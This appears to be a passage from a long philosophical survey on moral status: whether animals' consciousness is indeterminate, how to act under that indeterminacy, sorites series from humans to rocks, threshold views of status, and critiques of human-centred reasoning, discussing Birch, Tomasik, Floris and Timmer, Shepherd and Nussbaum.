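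*The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), an earlier post in the series, explains why he won't say that monkeys are partly conscious. He accepts a global workspace theory, on which animals resemble humans to different degrees and in different respects. But he thinks a state is either phenomenally conscious or not, since even a faint, blurred experience is definitely like something. People could choose a degree of resemblance and call every animal above it conscious, but that would be "a stipulation, not a discovery".

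His conclusion extends to human infants, whose minds also differ from an adult's. Most people regard infants as paradigm cases of moral status, so anyone who accepts both Carruthers's view and Birch's first premise faces a more serious problem with infants than with crabs.

*Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, a reply to Carruthers, argues that he applies a double standard. People find it equally obvious that consciousness does not come in degrees and that there is always a fact about whether it is present. Carruthers treats the first belief as beyond challenge but expects science to overturn the second. If he gave up the first instead, he could say that infants and monkeys are conscious to some degree.

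### Shea's reply

Nicholas Shea (not the reviewer of Peterson's book) offers another way to determine what the concept refers to. *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* (Shea 2012) defends the view that a concept refers to whatever explains why people can use it to make successful predictions. Suppose the house-hunter predicts that someone in "that sort of neighbourhood" will soon pick up the litter, and she is usually right. If she is right because these neighbourhoods lack poverty, and not because they lack guns, she has been talking about poverty all along, even if she never realised it.

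People also make predictions about consciousness. Someone who sees a face consciously will probably remember seeing it, but almost certainly won't if they perceive it unconsciously. People who have experienced colours can usually imagine them, and those who never have will struggle to. If F explained these patterns and N did not, then "consciousness" would refer to F, and a bird with F would be conscious.

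Birch answers that both properties explain them. A psychologist can say that the workspace passes information to memory, and a neuroscientist can describe the neurons that pass it. The explanations don't compete, because N is how the human brain carries out F. To tell F and N apart, we would need successful predictions about the consciousness of creatures that have only F, such as insects or robots. But we can't count a prediction about an insect's conscious experience as successful without already assuming that the insect is conscious.

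Birch is more receptive to Shea's reply when the choice is between two functional properties. Carruthers mainly worries about whether "consciousness" refers to having a workspace of any kind or to having one with the specific design of the human workspace. Birch suggests that one of these properties may contain just enough detail to explain the links with memory and imagination.

A defender of Shea could ask why the same preference for economy does not favour F over N. The link between seeing a face and remembering it depends on the information reaching memory, and different neurons could have carried it there just as well. Birch's best response is that two functional explanations compete with each other, but we need both a functional explanation and a neural one. Words also do not always refer to the less detailed property. Most people would not call a liquid water just because it did everything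 water does. Shea's reply gives F some advantage, but probably not enough to settle the matter. In *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, Bayne and Shea (2021) have since defended the broader strategy of studying consciousness as a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whether or not anyone has named it.

### Ways out of the argument

Some theories of mind avoid the problem. Dualists believe in a special property that matches what people ordinarily think about consciousness, so they can easily say what the word refers to. So can most Russellian monists, who think that physics describes only how matter behaves and that consciousness, or something like it, is part of matter's underlying nature. Birch makes an exception for those who think that particles have a tiny share of consciousness but that a whole animal's consciousness is just whatever our concepts track, because F and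 N would then be rivals again.

If consciousness is a special property, as these theories hold, it is unclear how anyone could find out which animals have it or how it fits into a scientific picture of the world.

Analytic functionalists, such as David Lewis, define mental states by the roles they play. They may have to choose between two meanings of "conscious", one for the role and one for the neural state that plays it in humans, but each meaning would be definite. Strong illusionists deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, so they would have to rebuild any ethics that relies on it. Birch thinks that rejecting type-B materialism for its unwelcome moral consequences would be wishful, though he allows that they are a reason to hope it is false.

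A materialist could instead reject the first premise. In *Sympathy and subjectivity*, Carruthers argues that the most basic mental harm is having one's desires thwarted, whether or not that feels like anything, so he can treat the consciousness of animals and infants as unimportant. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness ain't all that*, argues for taking seriously the view that moral status is based on functional properties and that consciousness may add little. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can confer moral status even on a being without welfare.

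If Carruthers is right, a crab that wants to escape from a pot has a moral claim on the cook that doesn't depend on what "consciousness" refers to. But reinforcement learning programs, which adjust their behaviour to earn numerical rewards, also represent some outcomes as better than others. Birch thinks most people see no moral significance in this because the programs feel nothing. Carruthers must either give an account of desire that includes the crab but excludes the simplest of these programs, or accept that thwarting them is a small harm.

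### How to act when there is no fact

A cook cannot wait for philosophers to agree before deciding how to kill a crab. Birch therefore separates what people objectively owe the animal, which may be indeterminate, from what they should decide to do. He examines four rules for getting from what is owed to a decision. He calls them blocking principles because they are meant to keep the indeterminacy out of practical decisions.

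The most permissive response adapts a proposal by the philosopher J. R. G. Williams. If an animal is neither determinately conscious nor determinately unconscious, people may treat it either way, provided they are consistent afterwards. Someone who decides that some feature F is what matters for a hen must apply the same standard to a clever octopus or a robot. This might be tolerable if indeterminate cases were rare. But if they include most birds, fish and invertebrates, one arbitrary choice will govern an enormous number of later decisions, and someone who chose differently would think many of them terribly wrong.

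Birch imagines a species of bird that evolves to introspect and think morally as humans do. The birds attend to their own experiences and form a concept much like our concept of consciousness. Their concept is indeterminate between F and the neurons that carry out F in a bird's brain. The permissive rule lets a bird choose the neurons. The bird may then treat humans as no more important than unconscious things that behave like humans, without any mistake in its reasoning.

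A stricter rule draws on the argument for precaution under ignorance. It says that people must treat an animal whose consciousness is indeterminate as conscious in every respect wherever it might suffer. The bird and humans would have to give each other full consideration. Birch objects that this rule treats indeterminacy as irrelevant. If a rescuer can save only one of two animals from torture, and only one is determinately conscious, he finds it plausible that she should save that one because her duty to it is definite.

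The two remaining rules allow for this. Both require people to treat indeterminate animals as conscious wherever they might suffer, but they differ on what to do when those animals' interests conflict with those of determinately conscious animals. One gives the determinate animals absolute priority, so sparing one pig mild discomfort would come before sparing any number of hens severe pain. The other only gives them extra weight, so if a pig's interests counted ten times as much as a hen's, eleven hens in pain would outweigh one pig in equal pain. Birch sees no non-arbitrary way to choose the number. He also thinks both rules favour mammals simply because they share our neural mechanisms, and the reasoning birds could use either rule to put mammals second.

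The strict rule seems to have the least serious fault of the four. The torture case is persuasive if the reader thinks the indeterminate animal may turn out to feel nothing, but on the theory Birch is examining, there is nothing more to find out. The animal has F, and the only open question is whether a human concept applies to its state. It is not obvious why that indeterminacy should make rescuing the animal less urgent.

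The example of the reasoning birds also suggests that ethics could avoid the indeterminacy even if the concept of consciousness remains indeterminate. If the birds would be wrong to dismiss humans for having the wrong neurons, humans would be wrong to dismiss the birds on that basis. Schwitzgebel and Garza's view that only psychological and social properties directly affect moral consideration supports this conclusion. People could then give higher priority to any being whose interests register through F, whatever "consciousness" refers to.

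Birch could object that this abandons his first premise, because it gives F the moral importance that he gives to consciousness. People would also have to decide how closely a crab's version of F must resemble the human one.

### Tomasik's choice

Brian Tomasik thinks we have to make decisions like this for every being. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, he argues that the question of what can suffer has no well-defined answer, unlike the question of what has mass, so people have to choose what to count as suffering. He still expects them to choose consistently, giving similar concern to things that differ only in trivial ways.

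He starts with two criteria. The Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability gives different versions of one person's brain equal moral weight if she could not tell from the inside which version she was. Suppose surgeons replaced her neurons one at a time with silicon chips that did exactly the same job. She would wake up unable to tell what her brain was made of, so the silicon version would matter as much as the original. On this criterion, N has no importance of its own.

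In 2016, about three years after writing most of the essay, Tomasik called this criterion slightly inadequate. Applying it requires already knowing which physical processes are versions of "you", but someone with enough ingenuity could interpret almost any process that way. What counts as telling yourself apart from another mind is also unclear. Requiring a correct statement would exclude a person who can no longer speak, and requiring a button press would exclude someone who cannot move. The criterion also leaves open how detailed a copy has to be. A computer simulation might reproduce a brain's behaviour without including its atoms, or even its individual neurons.

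The first criterion also doesn't cover other people, since anyone can tell herself apart from a stranger by checking her memories. Tomasik therefore adds the Criterion of Conscious Feeling. A being meets it if it can reflect, explicitly or implicitly, on its emotions as feeling like something. These emotions make its life go well or badly. He means the criterion to include young children and animals that cannot put anything into words.

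Tomasik knows that trivial systems can seem to pass this test. A few lines of code can check a variable called "mood" and make a character smile or cry. The program in some sense responds to its own state, but hardly anyone would care about it. Tomasik infers that people value a combination of many abilities, and that a being matters less as it loses more of them, with no point at which its importance suddenly disappears.

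Tomasik suggests comparing an unfamiliar process with what happens in us when we suffer and when we feel joy. If it is much more like what happens when we suffer, we count it as suffering. This comparison is better at distinguishing suffering from joy than at showing that either is present, since a slammed door might resemble a human in pain slightly more than a human in bliss. Tomasik would say that the door resembles both so faintly that it hardly matters.

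He also needs a way to exclude far-fetched interpretations. Suppose a video-game character runs away when someone shoots at it. A perverse observer could say that it loves bullets and is making the pleasure last. Tomasik proposes judging an interpretation by a version of Bayes's rule:

P(interpretation | algorithm) ∝ P(algorithm | interpretation) × P(interpretation)

The first term on the right measures how easily someone who knew only the interpretation could have written the algorithm. The second measures how common such cases are. Creatures that run from pleasures to prolong them are very rare, so the perverse interpretation scores badly.

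He illustrates how a person might arrive at a judgement with a sum in which being human adds 2 points, having desires 1.5, being intelligent 1, having eyes 0.7, being able to scream 0.5, and learning from reward 0.3. He does not defend these numbers, and he allows for more terms. With only these six, a typical adult human scores 6. A crab with eyes and desires that learns from reward scores 2.5, but someone who described its attempts to escape as reflexes, not desires, would give it 1. As with Tversky's model, the score depends a lot on how people first describe the crab.

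Tomasik also suggests the value he places on a dog might be within a factor of 2 of a human's, a chicken's within a factor of 4, and an insect's within a factor of 150. He says he is "just making up numbers". The numbers make his attitude more precise but don't give anyone else a reason to share it. He does not think wider concern is always better, because people have a limited amount of it, and any they give to simple algorithms is not available for animals being eaten alive.

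### Is the reach of concern discovered or decided?

A realist about consciousness will object that a crab in boiling water either feels something or feels nothing, and that neither our choices nor our comparisons with humans can change which. In the comments on *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers argued that his theory's failure to settle whether a cat is conscious counts against it only for someone who assumes that experience is an extra property, beyond everything that can be described from the outside. Eric Thomson answered that it counts against the theory if experiences are real, because a theory that cannot settle which creatures have them is incomplete.

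Tomasik considers a version of the objection in which someone is certain that it feels like something to be her, and wants to know whether it also feels like something to be her wall. He answers that she can be just as certain that there is a table in her kitchen, yet "table" is a category people impose on arrangements of atoms. He adds that brains constantly produce a simplified picture of their own activity, which is why the feeling of being conscious seems so basic. He would presumably say that our choice doesn't change what happens in the crab's nervous system in the pot, and that we decide whether it is enough like our own suffering to be called suffering, and how much to care.

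The comparison with a table is not fully convincing, because a person's toothache seems to hurt whether or not anyone classifies her state. Papineau's more careful answer is that his silicon doppelganger definitely feels however it feels, and that the vagueness is in our words "pain" and "conscious". When someone insists that it must either be like something to be the doppelganger or not, he doubts that the phrase "like something" draws a sharp line among cats, fish, slugs, plants and stones. A realist will feel that he has changed the subject. Papineau thinks this feeling comes from an illusion, built into the way people think about their own experience, that pain is something extra.

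Even if Papineau is right, researchers can still find out whether a crab has a workspace, whether it remembers injuries, and what it will give up to avoid them. Tomasik says that his own judgements depend on findings of this kind. In *The problem of animal consciousness*, Carruthers (2018) holds that once people stop asking whether animals are conscious, they can still ask how animals' minds work and how much minds organised in that way matter.

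Whether people discover or decide the answer to the moral question depends on more than the theory of consciousness. Wetlesen thinks there can be better and worse reasons for a moral claim even if nobody can prove it true. He could accept that there is no fact about whether a crab is conscious and still say that a cook who ignores its struggles is reasoning badly. Tomasik can say this only if the cook has overlooked something about the crab or is treating similar animals differently. If she knows all the facts about crabs, gives lobsters and prawns no weight either, and still does not care, he can try to change her feelings, but he cannot tell her that she has made a mistake.

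## Where does concern stop along a gradual series?

Suppose the cook does come to care about crabs. Prawns are much like crabs, so she includes them too, and then barnacles because they are much like prawns. By the same reasoning she could go on to sponges and seaweed without finding a good place to stop. Better biology might not help her, because even if she knew exactly which capacities each creature had, she would still have to decide how much of a capacity is enough.

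### From an adult human to a rock

Imagine a row of things numbered from 0 to 10,000, each nearly identical to its neighbours. Number 0 is a healthy adult human, and number 1 is the same except for a very slightly worse memory. Further along, language, the ability to plan and any sense of self gradually disappear. Later beings have only a few dim sensations, and those after them feel nothing, though they still keep themselves alive. Their bodies then become simpler until the row ends at number 10,000, which is a rock.

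Philosophers call this a sorites series, after the Greek word for heap, because the original puzzle involves removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time. It leads to the following argument.

1. Number 0 has moral status.
2. If any being in the row has moral status, so does the next.
3. So number 10,000, the rock, has moral status.

The conclusion is absurd, and the second premise is just as dangerous in reverse. It also implies that if any being in the series lacks moral status, the one before it does too. Someone who started from the rock could therefore use the same premise to conclude that the healthy adult has no moral status.

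Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, gives a version in which a single cell develops in an artificial incubator until it is a three-year-old child. Suppose that it is permissible to destroy the cell to save a cat, and that one more millisecond of development never changes whether this is permissible. It follows that it is permissible to kill the three-year-old to save the cat.

Formal equality allows different treatment wherever there is a relevant difference, and a small loss of a relevant capacity is a small relevant difference. The premise about neighbours therefore doesn't follow from formal equality, although it looks like an application of it. The error in ignoring one small loss is minor, but it adds up over thousands of them.

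Resemblance to the adult human can fade along a chain even when each being closely resembles the one before it. Suppose each being keeps 95 per cent of its predecessor's resemblance to the adult human, and that the losses multiply. About 60 per cent of the resemblance (0.95¹⁰) remains after 10 steps, and about 8 per cent after 50. These figures depend on the assumption that losses multiply. If each step removed five percentage points instead, half the resemblance would remain after 10 steps and none after 20.

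The two ends of a gradual series can differ even when there is no obvious line between them. Dougherty quotes the philosopher Samuel Clarke, who observed in the early eighteenth century that two colours as different as black and white can run into each other so gradually that even a skilful eye cannot find the boundary.

### Three accounts of the boundary

Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries that people cannot find. Schoenfield's *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016) describes Timothy Williamson's version, on which an exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. The number depends on how everyone uses the word "bald", and slightly different usage would have shifted it by a hair or so. Anyone who named the right number would therefore have guessed it by luck rather than known it. On this account, the row contains a last being with moral status, perhaps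 number 6,214, and the second premise is false of that being and the one after it.

Supervaluationists think that people have never settled exactly where the boundary lies, which leaves many acceptable places to draw it. They count a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable boundary, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable boundaries all fall between numbers 6,000 and 7,000. Then number 5,000 has moral status, number 8,000 doesn't, and there is no fact about whether number 6,500 does. The second premise is false, because every acceptable boundary separates some pair of neighbours. But different boundaries separate different pairs, so nobody can point to the pair where the premise fails.

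Other philosophers think statements can be partly true. The claim that a being has moral status might be completely true of number 6,000, half true of number 6,500 and completely false of number 7,000. The claim would lose a thousandth of its truth at each step, so on a common way of calculating, each instance of the second premise in this stretch would be 99.9 per cent true. The argument goes wrong by treating these thousand nearly true premises as wholly true.

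### What each account implies for moral status

If there is a sharp but unknown boundary, it is permissible at one moment to destroy the embryo in Dougherty's incubator to save a cat, and impermissible a moment later. Dougherty suggests that people who accept this may have to rethink how much the difference between permissible and impermissible matters, since it can depend on a microscopic change.

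Precise numbers also seem out of place in ethics. In *Moral Vagueness*, Constantinescu finds it comic that Socrates puts the difference between the just and the unjust man's pleasure at 729, and prefers Aristotle's advice to state such truths roughly. According to Schoenfield, Constantinescu also argues that a moral reason must be something a person could recognise if her reasoning were as good as possible. This objection has less force against Williamson, because the boundaries he posits are extremely hard to find but perhaps not unknowable in principle. Hawthorne (2022) argues in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* that several recent objections to the epistemicist account of morality fail.

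Supervaluationism explains why further research on an embryo might never settle its status. But Schoenfield thinks this account makes the embryo's status depend too much on language. She imagines a couple who agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". They calculate overnight that the abortion is permissible on every acceptable way of making the word precise, and they stop worrying.

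Hardly anyone would settle the question like this. The example is especially awkward for moral realists in Schoenfield's sense, who believe that moral facts do not depend on how people think or talk. It also counts against Williamson, because the boundaries he posits also depend on usage. Schoenfield concludes that if realism is true and morality is vague, the vagueness must be in the world, and would remain even for someone who knew everything and spoke a perfect language. Many philosophers doubt that the world can be vague, and she accepts that they may see her argument as a reason to reject realism.

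*Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) disputes her assumption that linguistic data could resolve moral indeterminacy. If usage leaves a question open, more data about usage may only confirm that it is open. This reply is less effective when usage has already settled the question and the couple are merely unsure of the answer, because the data could then reveal it.

Non-realists can accept a boundary that depends on us. Tomasik, for example, thinks people have to choose what to count as suffering, so he can say the middle of the series is unclear because nobody has chosen yet. Dougherty raises the possibility that someone who judges a case to be indeterminate is simply ambivalent about it.

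Nobody can turn a degree of truth into a degree of moral status without a separate moral argument, and the same is true of the proportions on a map of moral patients. Degree theorists also have to explain what makes it half true rather than three-quarters true that an embryo has full moral status. If they appeal to linguistic usage, then an anthropologist could again settle the moral question by studying how people use words.

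Vagueness may help to explain why disputes about abortion last so long. Dougherty reports that Russ Shafer-Landau and other realists argue that we should not expect people to agree when a moral question has no definite answer. However, well-informed people could agree that the case is borderline, as they do about a cat that is no longer quite a kitten. Shafer-Landau accepts this, and replies that people can fail to agree on a verdict without contradicting each other. But activists on opposite sides of the abortion debate do contradict each other, so his reply covers only part of the dispute.

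Any plausible theory of moral status will have some unclear cases. Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, argues that if everything about the mind is ultimately physical, then sentience, preference and rationality all have borderline cases. He cites Cutter's *The metaphysical implications of the moral significance of consciousness* (2017) for the point that complex physical and functional properties rarely have perfectly sharp boundaries. Borderline cases are therefore no reason to prefer one of these properties to another. Dung expects them to be few, whereas the indeterminacy between a function and its neural mechanism affects a large class of animals.

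### How status might change along the row

So far the argument has treated moral status as something a being has or lacks. Regan's theory has this form, since every subject of a life has the same inherent value. It draws a single line, and a being just above that line has the same status as an adult human, while one just below it may have none on this basis.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls treated everyone who meets a minimum requirement as equal. The requirement is moral personality, the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of one's own good. People have these abilities to different degrees, but Rawls considered moral personality a "range property," which everyone within a certain range has equally. His example was the property of being inside a circle, which all the points inside share equally even though some are nearer the centre.

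The comparison shows that equality above a threshold is coherent, but not why being inside should matter more than being near the centre. Ian Carter argues that it does because respect for persons involves treating them as opaque, which means refusing to assess their abilities once they have reached the minimum. A government that ranked its citizens by their powers of reasoning would insult even those it ranked highly. Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, also appeals to an attitude owed to holders of moral status to explain why differences above the threshold do not matter. Both accounts help to justify equality among those who qualify. But someone must assess a being's abilities at least once to find out whether it qualifies, and respect for those already included does not determine where the minimum should be.

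In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Kagan defends full gradation and objects to any sharp cut-off. On his view, an elephant's interests count for more than a lizard's comparable interests because the elephant has greater mental capacities. He also holds that any being with any autonomy has some protection against being sacrificed for the greater good, and that this protection is stronger the more autonomy the being has.

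Treating moral concern as a matter of degree removes much of the need to find a cutoff. Schoenfield notes that a purely graded moral theory, with no on-or-off terms such as "permissible", would contain no vagueness about permissibility. But a surgeon deciding whether to operate would still need a yes or a no. A worse problem is that people differ in autonomy, so their rights would differ in strength. Kagan avoids some of this by recommending a few broad levels for practical purposes, but those levels need thresholds too.

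The top of the scale is also uncertain. Clarke and Savulescu think there could be beings with a higher moral status than ordinary adult humans. Full gradation allows this for any being whose capacities greatly exceed ours, while Rawls's structure would make such a being our equal.

Several philosophers combine these structures. DeGrazia has considered a view on which status rises with a being's capacities and levels off at personhood, much as in Wetlesen's grading rule. McMahan once proposed an intermediate status for infants and the higher primates, and later considered a series of degrees rising to full moral status.

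### The arbitrariness objection

Suppose that degree *x* of some property is enough for moral status and the slightly lower degree *x* − 1 is not. In *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025), Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer argue that nobody can give a principled reason why such a small difference should matter so much. This objection applies even if everyone agrees on which property is relevant. It is separate from the complaint Carter answers, that theories ignore differences above the threshold.

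Many philosophers reply that the threshold is vague but that this vagueness is harmless. Floris and Timmer illustrate this reply with the voting age. A voting age of three is clearly too low and thirty is clearly too high, and with some thought people might narrow the range to between 16 and 21. They must still choose a number within that range, but the range itself is not arbitrary. Similarly, the approximate location of the threshold for moral status might be well justified even though nobody can place it exactly.

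Floris and Timmer give two answers. First, a vague zone must end somewhere, or it would spread over the whole scale. A being just inside the zone would have indeterminate status while its neighbour just outside had none, and this difference is as hard to justify as the original one. Second, vagueness is harder to accept when the stakes are high. A parent can tell a child to play outside until dark without defining "dark", because little depends on the exact minute. But whether it is permissible to kill a being may depend on its moral status, and McMahan describes the boundary of full status as "not so much a line as a chasm".

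Adding an intermediate status makes each drop in status smaller, but it also adds another line to draw. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, argues that McMahan's proposal fails for this kind of theory. He thinks equality must rest on a property that beings either have or lack, and tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness.

Some properties begin at an exact point on a scale. Water can be colder or warmer, but it freezes at a definite temperature. Exam scores can range from 0 to 100, but each student either passes or fails. Floris and Timmer reply that physics explains the freezing point and a convention fixes the pass mark, but neither can explain where moral personality begins. No law of nature determines how much reasoning ability is morally sufficient, and a convention could repeat the prejudices of the people who made it.

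Floris and Timmer make a similar reply to Kagan's claim that any degree of autonomy counts. Autonomy depends on simpler abilities, such as remembering and comparing options, which also come in degrees, so someone still has to say how much of them amounts to the smallest degree of autonomy. Kagan can answer that this is a question about what autonomy is, not about how much of it matters. Floris and Timmer grant that it is reasonable to respect the choices of all and only the beings that can choose, but they think the boundary of that group remains arbitrary.

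Giving *equal* status to every being with any autonomy would have an even stranger result. Richard Arneson imagines a creature that makes only three choices in its life, one per decade, each time deciding to have lunch. On this view, the creature would be the moral equal of a human adult.

### The moderate discontinuity view

Floris and Timmer conclude that theories of moral status need thresholds but cannot justify exactly where to put them. They therefore propose the moderate discontinuity view, two claims that would make thresholds less important.

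- **The Moderate Claim:** beings close to a threshold but on opposite sides of it differ only moderately in moral status.
- **The Degree Claim:** any large difference in status between beings on opposite sides depends on how far they are from the threshold.

In their example, the relevant capacity runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold for personhood is 5. A dolphin is at 4, a three-year-old child at 6 and an adult at 10. The table adds a mouse at 2 and shows how much a comparable interest of each being might count. The numbers are illustrative.

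| Structure | Mouse | Dolphin | Child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, with a line at 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Large jump at 5, equality above it | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Full gradation | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Small jump at 5, equality above it | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Most defenders of human equality want the large jump, because they believe that all persons have equal moral status and that this status is far higher than any animal's. Floris and Timmer argue that no principled theory can support both beliefs. The child is only just above the threshold and the dolphin only just below it, so the child's status can be only moderately higher than the dolphin's. If the adult is the child's equal, the adult's status is also only moderately higher than the dolphin's. Placing the adult far above the dolphin, as full gradation does, would also place the adult far above the child.

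Since hardly anyone will give up equality, they recommend giving up superiority. Persons would still have some priority when comparable interests conflict, but minor benefits such as entertainment would not justify harming dolphins or great apes.

The conclusion is less sweeping for animals far from the threshold. In the last row of the table, an adult's interest counts one and a half times as much as a dolphin's but three times as much as a mouse's. The size of the gap between adult and mouse depends on how steeply status rises below the threshold, which the two claims do not determine.

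### A slope in place of a line

The best reply draws on Schoenfield's point about other moral thresholds, such as how many lives must be saved to justify harming one person. If moral vagueness is in the world itself, there may be no first case past the threshold, although critics of these thresholds often assume there is one.

A defender of a threshold for moral status can say the same. Floris and Timmer ask why *x* is enough when *x* − 1 is not, but she has never claimed that of any particular *x*. She has to justify only the general location of the zone. She can add that its edges may be blurred too. Orange has no sharp boundary with red or yellow, yet it does not cover the whole spectrum. If she judged each being in the row in turn, she would have to stop answering "clearly yes" at some point, and the exact point would be arbitrary. But that point might reflect only how she answers, not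 what the beings deserve.

She can also answer the worry about high stakes. Suppose status rises steadily from 4 at the dolphin's position to 10 at the child's, and then stays level. It rises by 3 for each degree of capacity, so two beings a hundredth of a degree apart differ in status by only 0.03. No tiny difference in capacity makes a great moral difference, but the child and the adult are equal and both are far above the dolphin. The Degree Claim allows this, because status still depends on distance when the slope is steep. The Moderate Claim rules it out only if the dolphin and the child count as close, and the defender can reply that they are on opposite sides of the zone.

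This is a good defence of thresholds, but the location of the slope still needs a justification. Suppose the steep section ran from 3 to 5 instead, with status rising from 3 to 10. The dolphin would be in the middle of it, with a status of 6.5 instead of 4. If she has no reason to prefer one slope to the other, her choice of where to put it is still arbitrary.

She therefore needs to show that something important changes within a short stretch of the scale. Consciousness might be such a change if it appears fairly suddenly when simpler capacities combine, and Floris and Timmer think this account is more promising for consciousness than for autonomy. But a slope there would probably put dolphins and mice at the top along with humans. To keep persons far above every animal, she would have to place the slope at something like the ability to give and respond to reasons. Newborn babies would then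 be at the bottom, unless she credited them with a capability they cannot yet use. She would also have to answer Norcross, who sees no reason why an ability that explains a person's duties should make that person's suffering count for more.

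## Does starting from human beings distort the result?

Anyone who wants to keep persons far above every other animal can look for an ability that only persons have and put the threshold there. Shepherd thinks much of the writing on moral status makes a similar mistake. Philosophers assume that the healthy adult human is the paradigm case and then look for the features that make this true, but many never argue for the assumption. If it is false, the search may have been misguided from the start.

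Imagine a society of cellists who agree that the cello is the finest instrument and try to discover why. One member proposes its warm tone, and another its closeness to the human voice. Both proposals may describe the cello correctly, and both will rank the trumpet low, but nothing in the inquiry could show the cellists that they were wrong to rank the cello first.

Shepherd objects to treating adult humans as the model for everyone else's moral status, though he does not dispute that they have it. His objection is strongest against theories that also assume humans have the highest status there is.

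### What is valuable in a mental life?

Shepherd's value-first approach starts with what is valuable in a mental life, then turns to whose lives matter and how much. His own answer to the first question is affective experience, meaning experience that feels good or bad, such as the painfulness of pain, the gnawing of boredom or the frustration of an unsolvable puzzle. He claims that an experience has value of its own, positive or negative, if and only if it is affective. On this view, a mental life without any affective experiences would have no value of its own, however intelligent the subject.

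Shepherd supports this claim with a thought experiment by the philosopher Andrew Lee about a creature that experiences only a slight brightness. He finds a world containing only this creature no more valuable than a world containing only a creature with no experiences. Chalmers's Vulcan is a harder case for Shepherd, because its life seems to matter even though it feels no pleasure or pain.

Shepherd thinks the value of an experience depends on more than how it feels. Watching a loved one suffer may feel much like watching a film character suffer, but he thinks the rest of the experience affects how bad it is. He concludes that a being's capacity for valuable experience depends on its whole mind. He compares this dependence to that of a painter, whose work depends on her skill and on the colours, brushes and canvases in the room.

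He calls this capacity phenomenal richness and suggests measuring it in three ways. Size is the number and variety of qualities a being can experience. Complexity is how many of them it can bring together in one experience. Coherence is how well its experiences make sense together over time.

On this account, humans do not obviously have a higher moral status than many other animals. To show that they do, we would need evidence from a mature science of both human and animal minds that human experience is richer. Shepherd also sees no obvious upper limit to richness, and so doubts that we need the idea of full moral status.

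The approach can also change how we rank animals. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that spiders may perceive the world in sophisticated ways but have little motivating feeling, and that the reverse may be true of gastropods, such as snails and slugs. If so, Shepherd's account gives a reason to protect snails before spiders, whereas someone looking for intelligence like ours might well put spiders first.

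### Does the value-first approach avoid relying on cases?

Shepherd relies on a judgement about Lee's two worlds, which are themselves cases. His examples of affective experience also come from human life, including the warm feeling of remembering a first love. Coherence also seems like something a human would think of, since it gives a life structure and narrative. A creature that lived entirely in the present would score badly on coherence, but it isn't clear that the creature's pains would matter less.

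Shepherd also starts from humans when he considers how to measure richness. He describes the Perturbational Complexity Index, a score for how complex a brain's response is when researchers stimulate it, for example with a magnetic pulse. Researchers can use it to distinguish wakefulness from some stages of sleep in healthy adults, and to distinguish groups of patients with brain injuries better than chance. Shepherd hopes that if researchers establish a reliable link between psychological sophistication and richness in humans, they may be able to infer something similar in other animals. But the index measures activity in the thalamus and cortex, which some animals, such as crabs, don't have.

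In a later paper, *Non-human moral status*, Shepherd gives a reason to distrust his own starting point. He points out that people who ask whether a being without consciousness could have a valuable life usually consult their own minds. Everything they find there by introspection is conscious, so they have no similar access to whatever might be valuable in a mind that is not. They imagine such a mind as their own with consciousness removed and conclude that nothing of value remains, a conclusion Shepherd thinks rests on ignorance.

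He then imagines two creatures without consciousness. One has about as many neurons as a snail and can do little more than move, mate and learn in crude ways. The other pursues long-term plans, acquires knowledge, and raises and cares for its young. Shepherd asks whether people may exterminate them for a minor convenience, such as clearing a field for a mediocre music festival, and leans towards protecting at least the more sophisticated one. His answer is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that a life without affective experience has no value of its own. It also shows how difficult it is to avoid starting from humans, because he identifies what is good for the creature by its likeness to desire, knowledge and achievement in human lives.

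The approach still has the advantage of not assuming where humans rank. A person can learn from her own toothache that pain is bad, and this leaves open whether a pig has more or less of what matters than she does. If she had begun by judging that humans rank highest, she could not have discovered that this was wrong.

### "So like us"

Campaigners for animals often deliberately appeal to human resemblance. They argue that a just society treats like entities alike, so animals that share the characteristics that define human beings should receive equivalent protection. Taimie Bryant (2007) examines this argument in *Similarity or Difference as a Basis for Justice* and asks whether animals must be like humans before the law protects them from humans. According to *Second wave animal ethics and (global) animal law*, which cites Bryant, the argument is appealing because social justice movements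 have often succeeded by convincing a dominant group that the people it mistreated were not so different from its own members.

The most influential critic of this strategy is the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who calls it the "So Like Us" approach in *Working with and for Animals* (2017) and discusses it again in her book *Justice for Animals* (2022). Her main target is Steven Wise, a lawyer who led the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that seeks legal rights for some animals. Wise argued that great apes, elephants, whales and dolphins should have such rights because they are self-aware, direct their own lives and can think about their own future.

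Nussbaum objects that starting from human beings keeps the old idea of a ladder of nature with humans at the top, and only extends moral concern to a few more species. Humans come first in tests of language and IQ, but humans invented those tests. Many birds remember distant places far better than we do, dogs hear higher sounds, and elephants hear lower ones. Nussbaum thinks forms of life differ in too many ways for anyone to rank them on a single scale.

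Looking for likeness to humans can also draw attention to the wrong abilities. A documentary about Wise's work, *Unlocking the Cage* (2016), dwells on apes that have learned sign language, including a gorilla that makes the sign for "sad" while watching a film of a child leaving its family. Apes in the wild do not use sign language and have their own ways of expressing emotion to each other. Nussbaum calls the signing a "pet trick" and cannot see why Wise admires it while condemning people who teach apes to do karate kicks.

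Nussbaum adds that Wise's argument does not help pigs and chickens. If campaigners later defend chickens on the grounds that chickens suffer, people may reasonably ask why sign language ever mattered. Wise knew his argument was narrow and called it the first salvo in a longer war, but Nussbaum thinks a strategy built on likeness to humans leads away from the wider goal.

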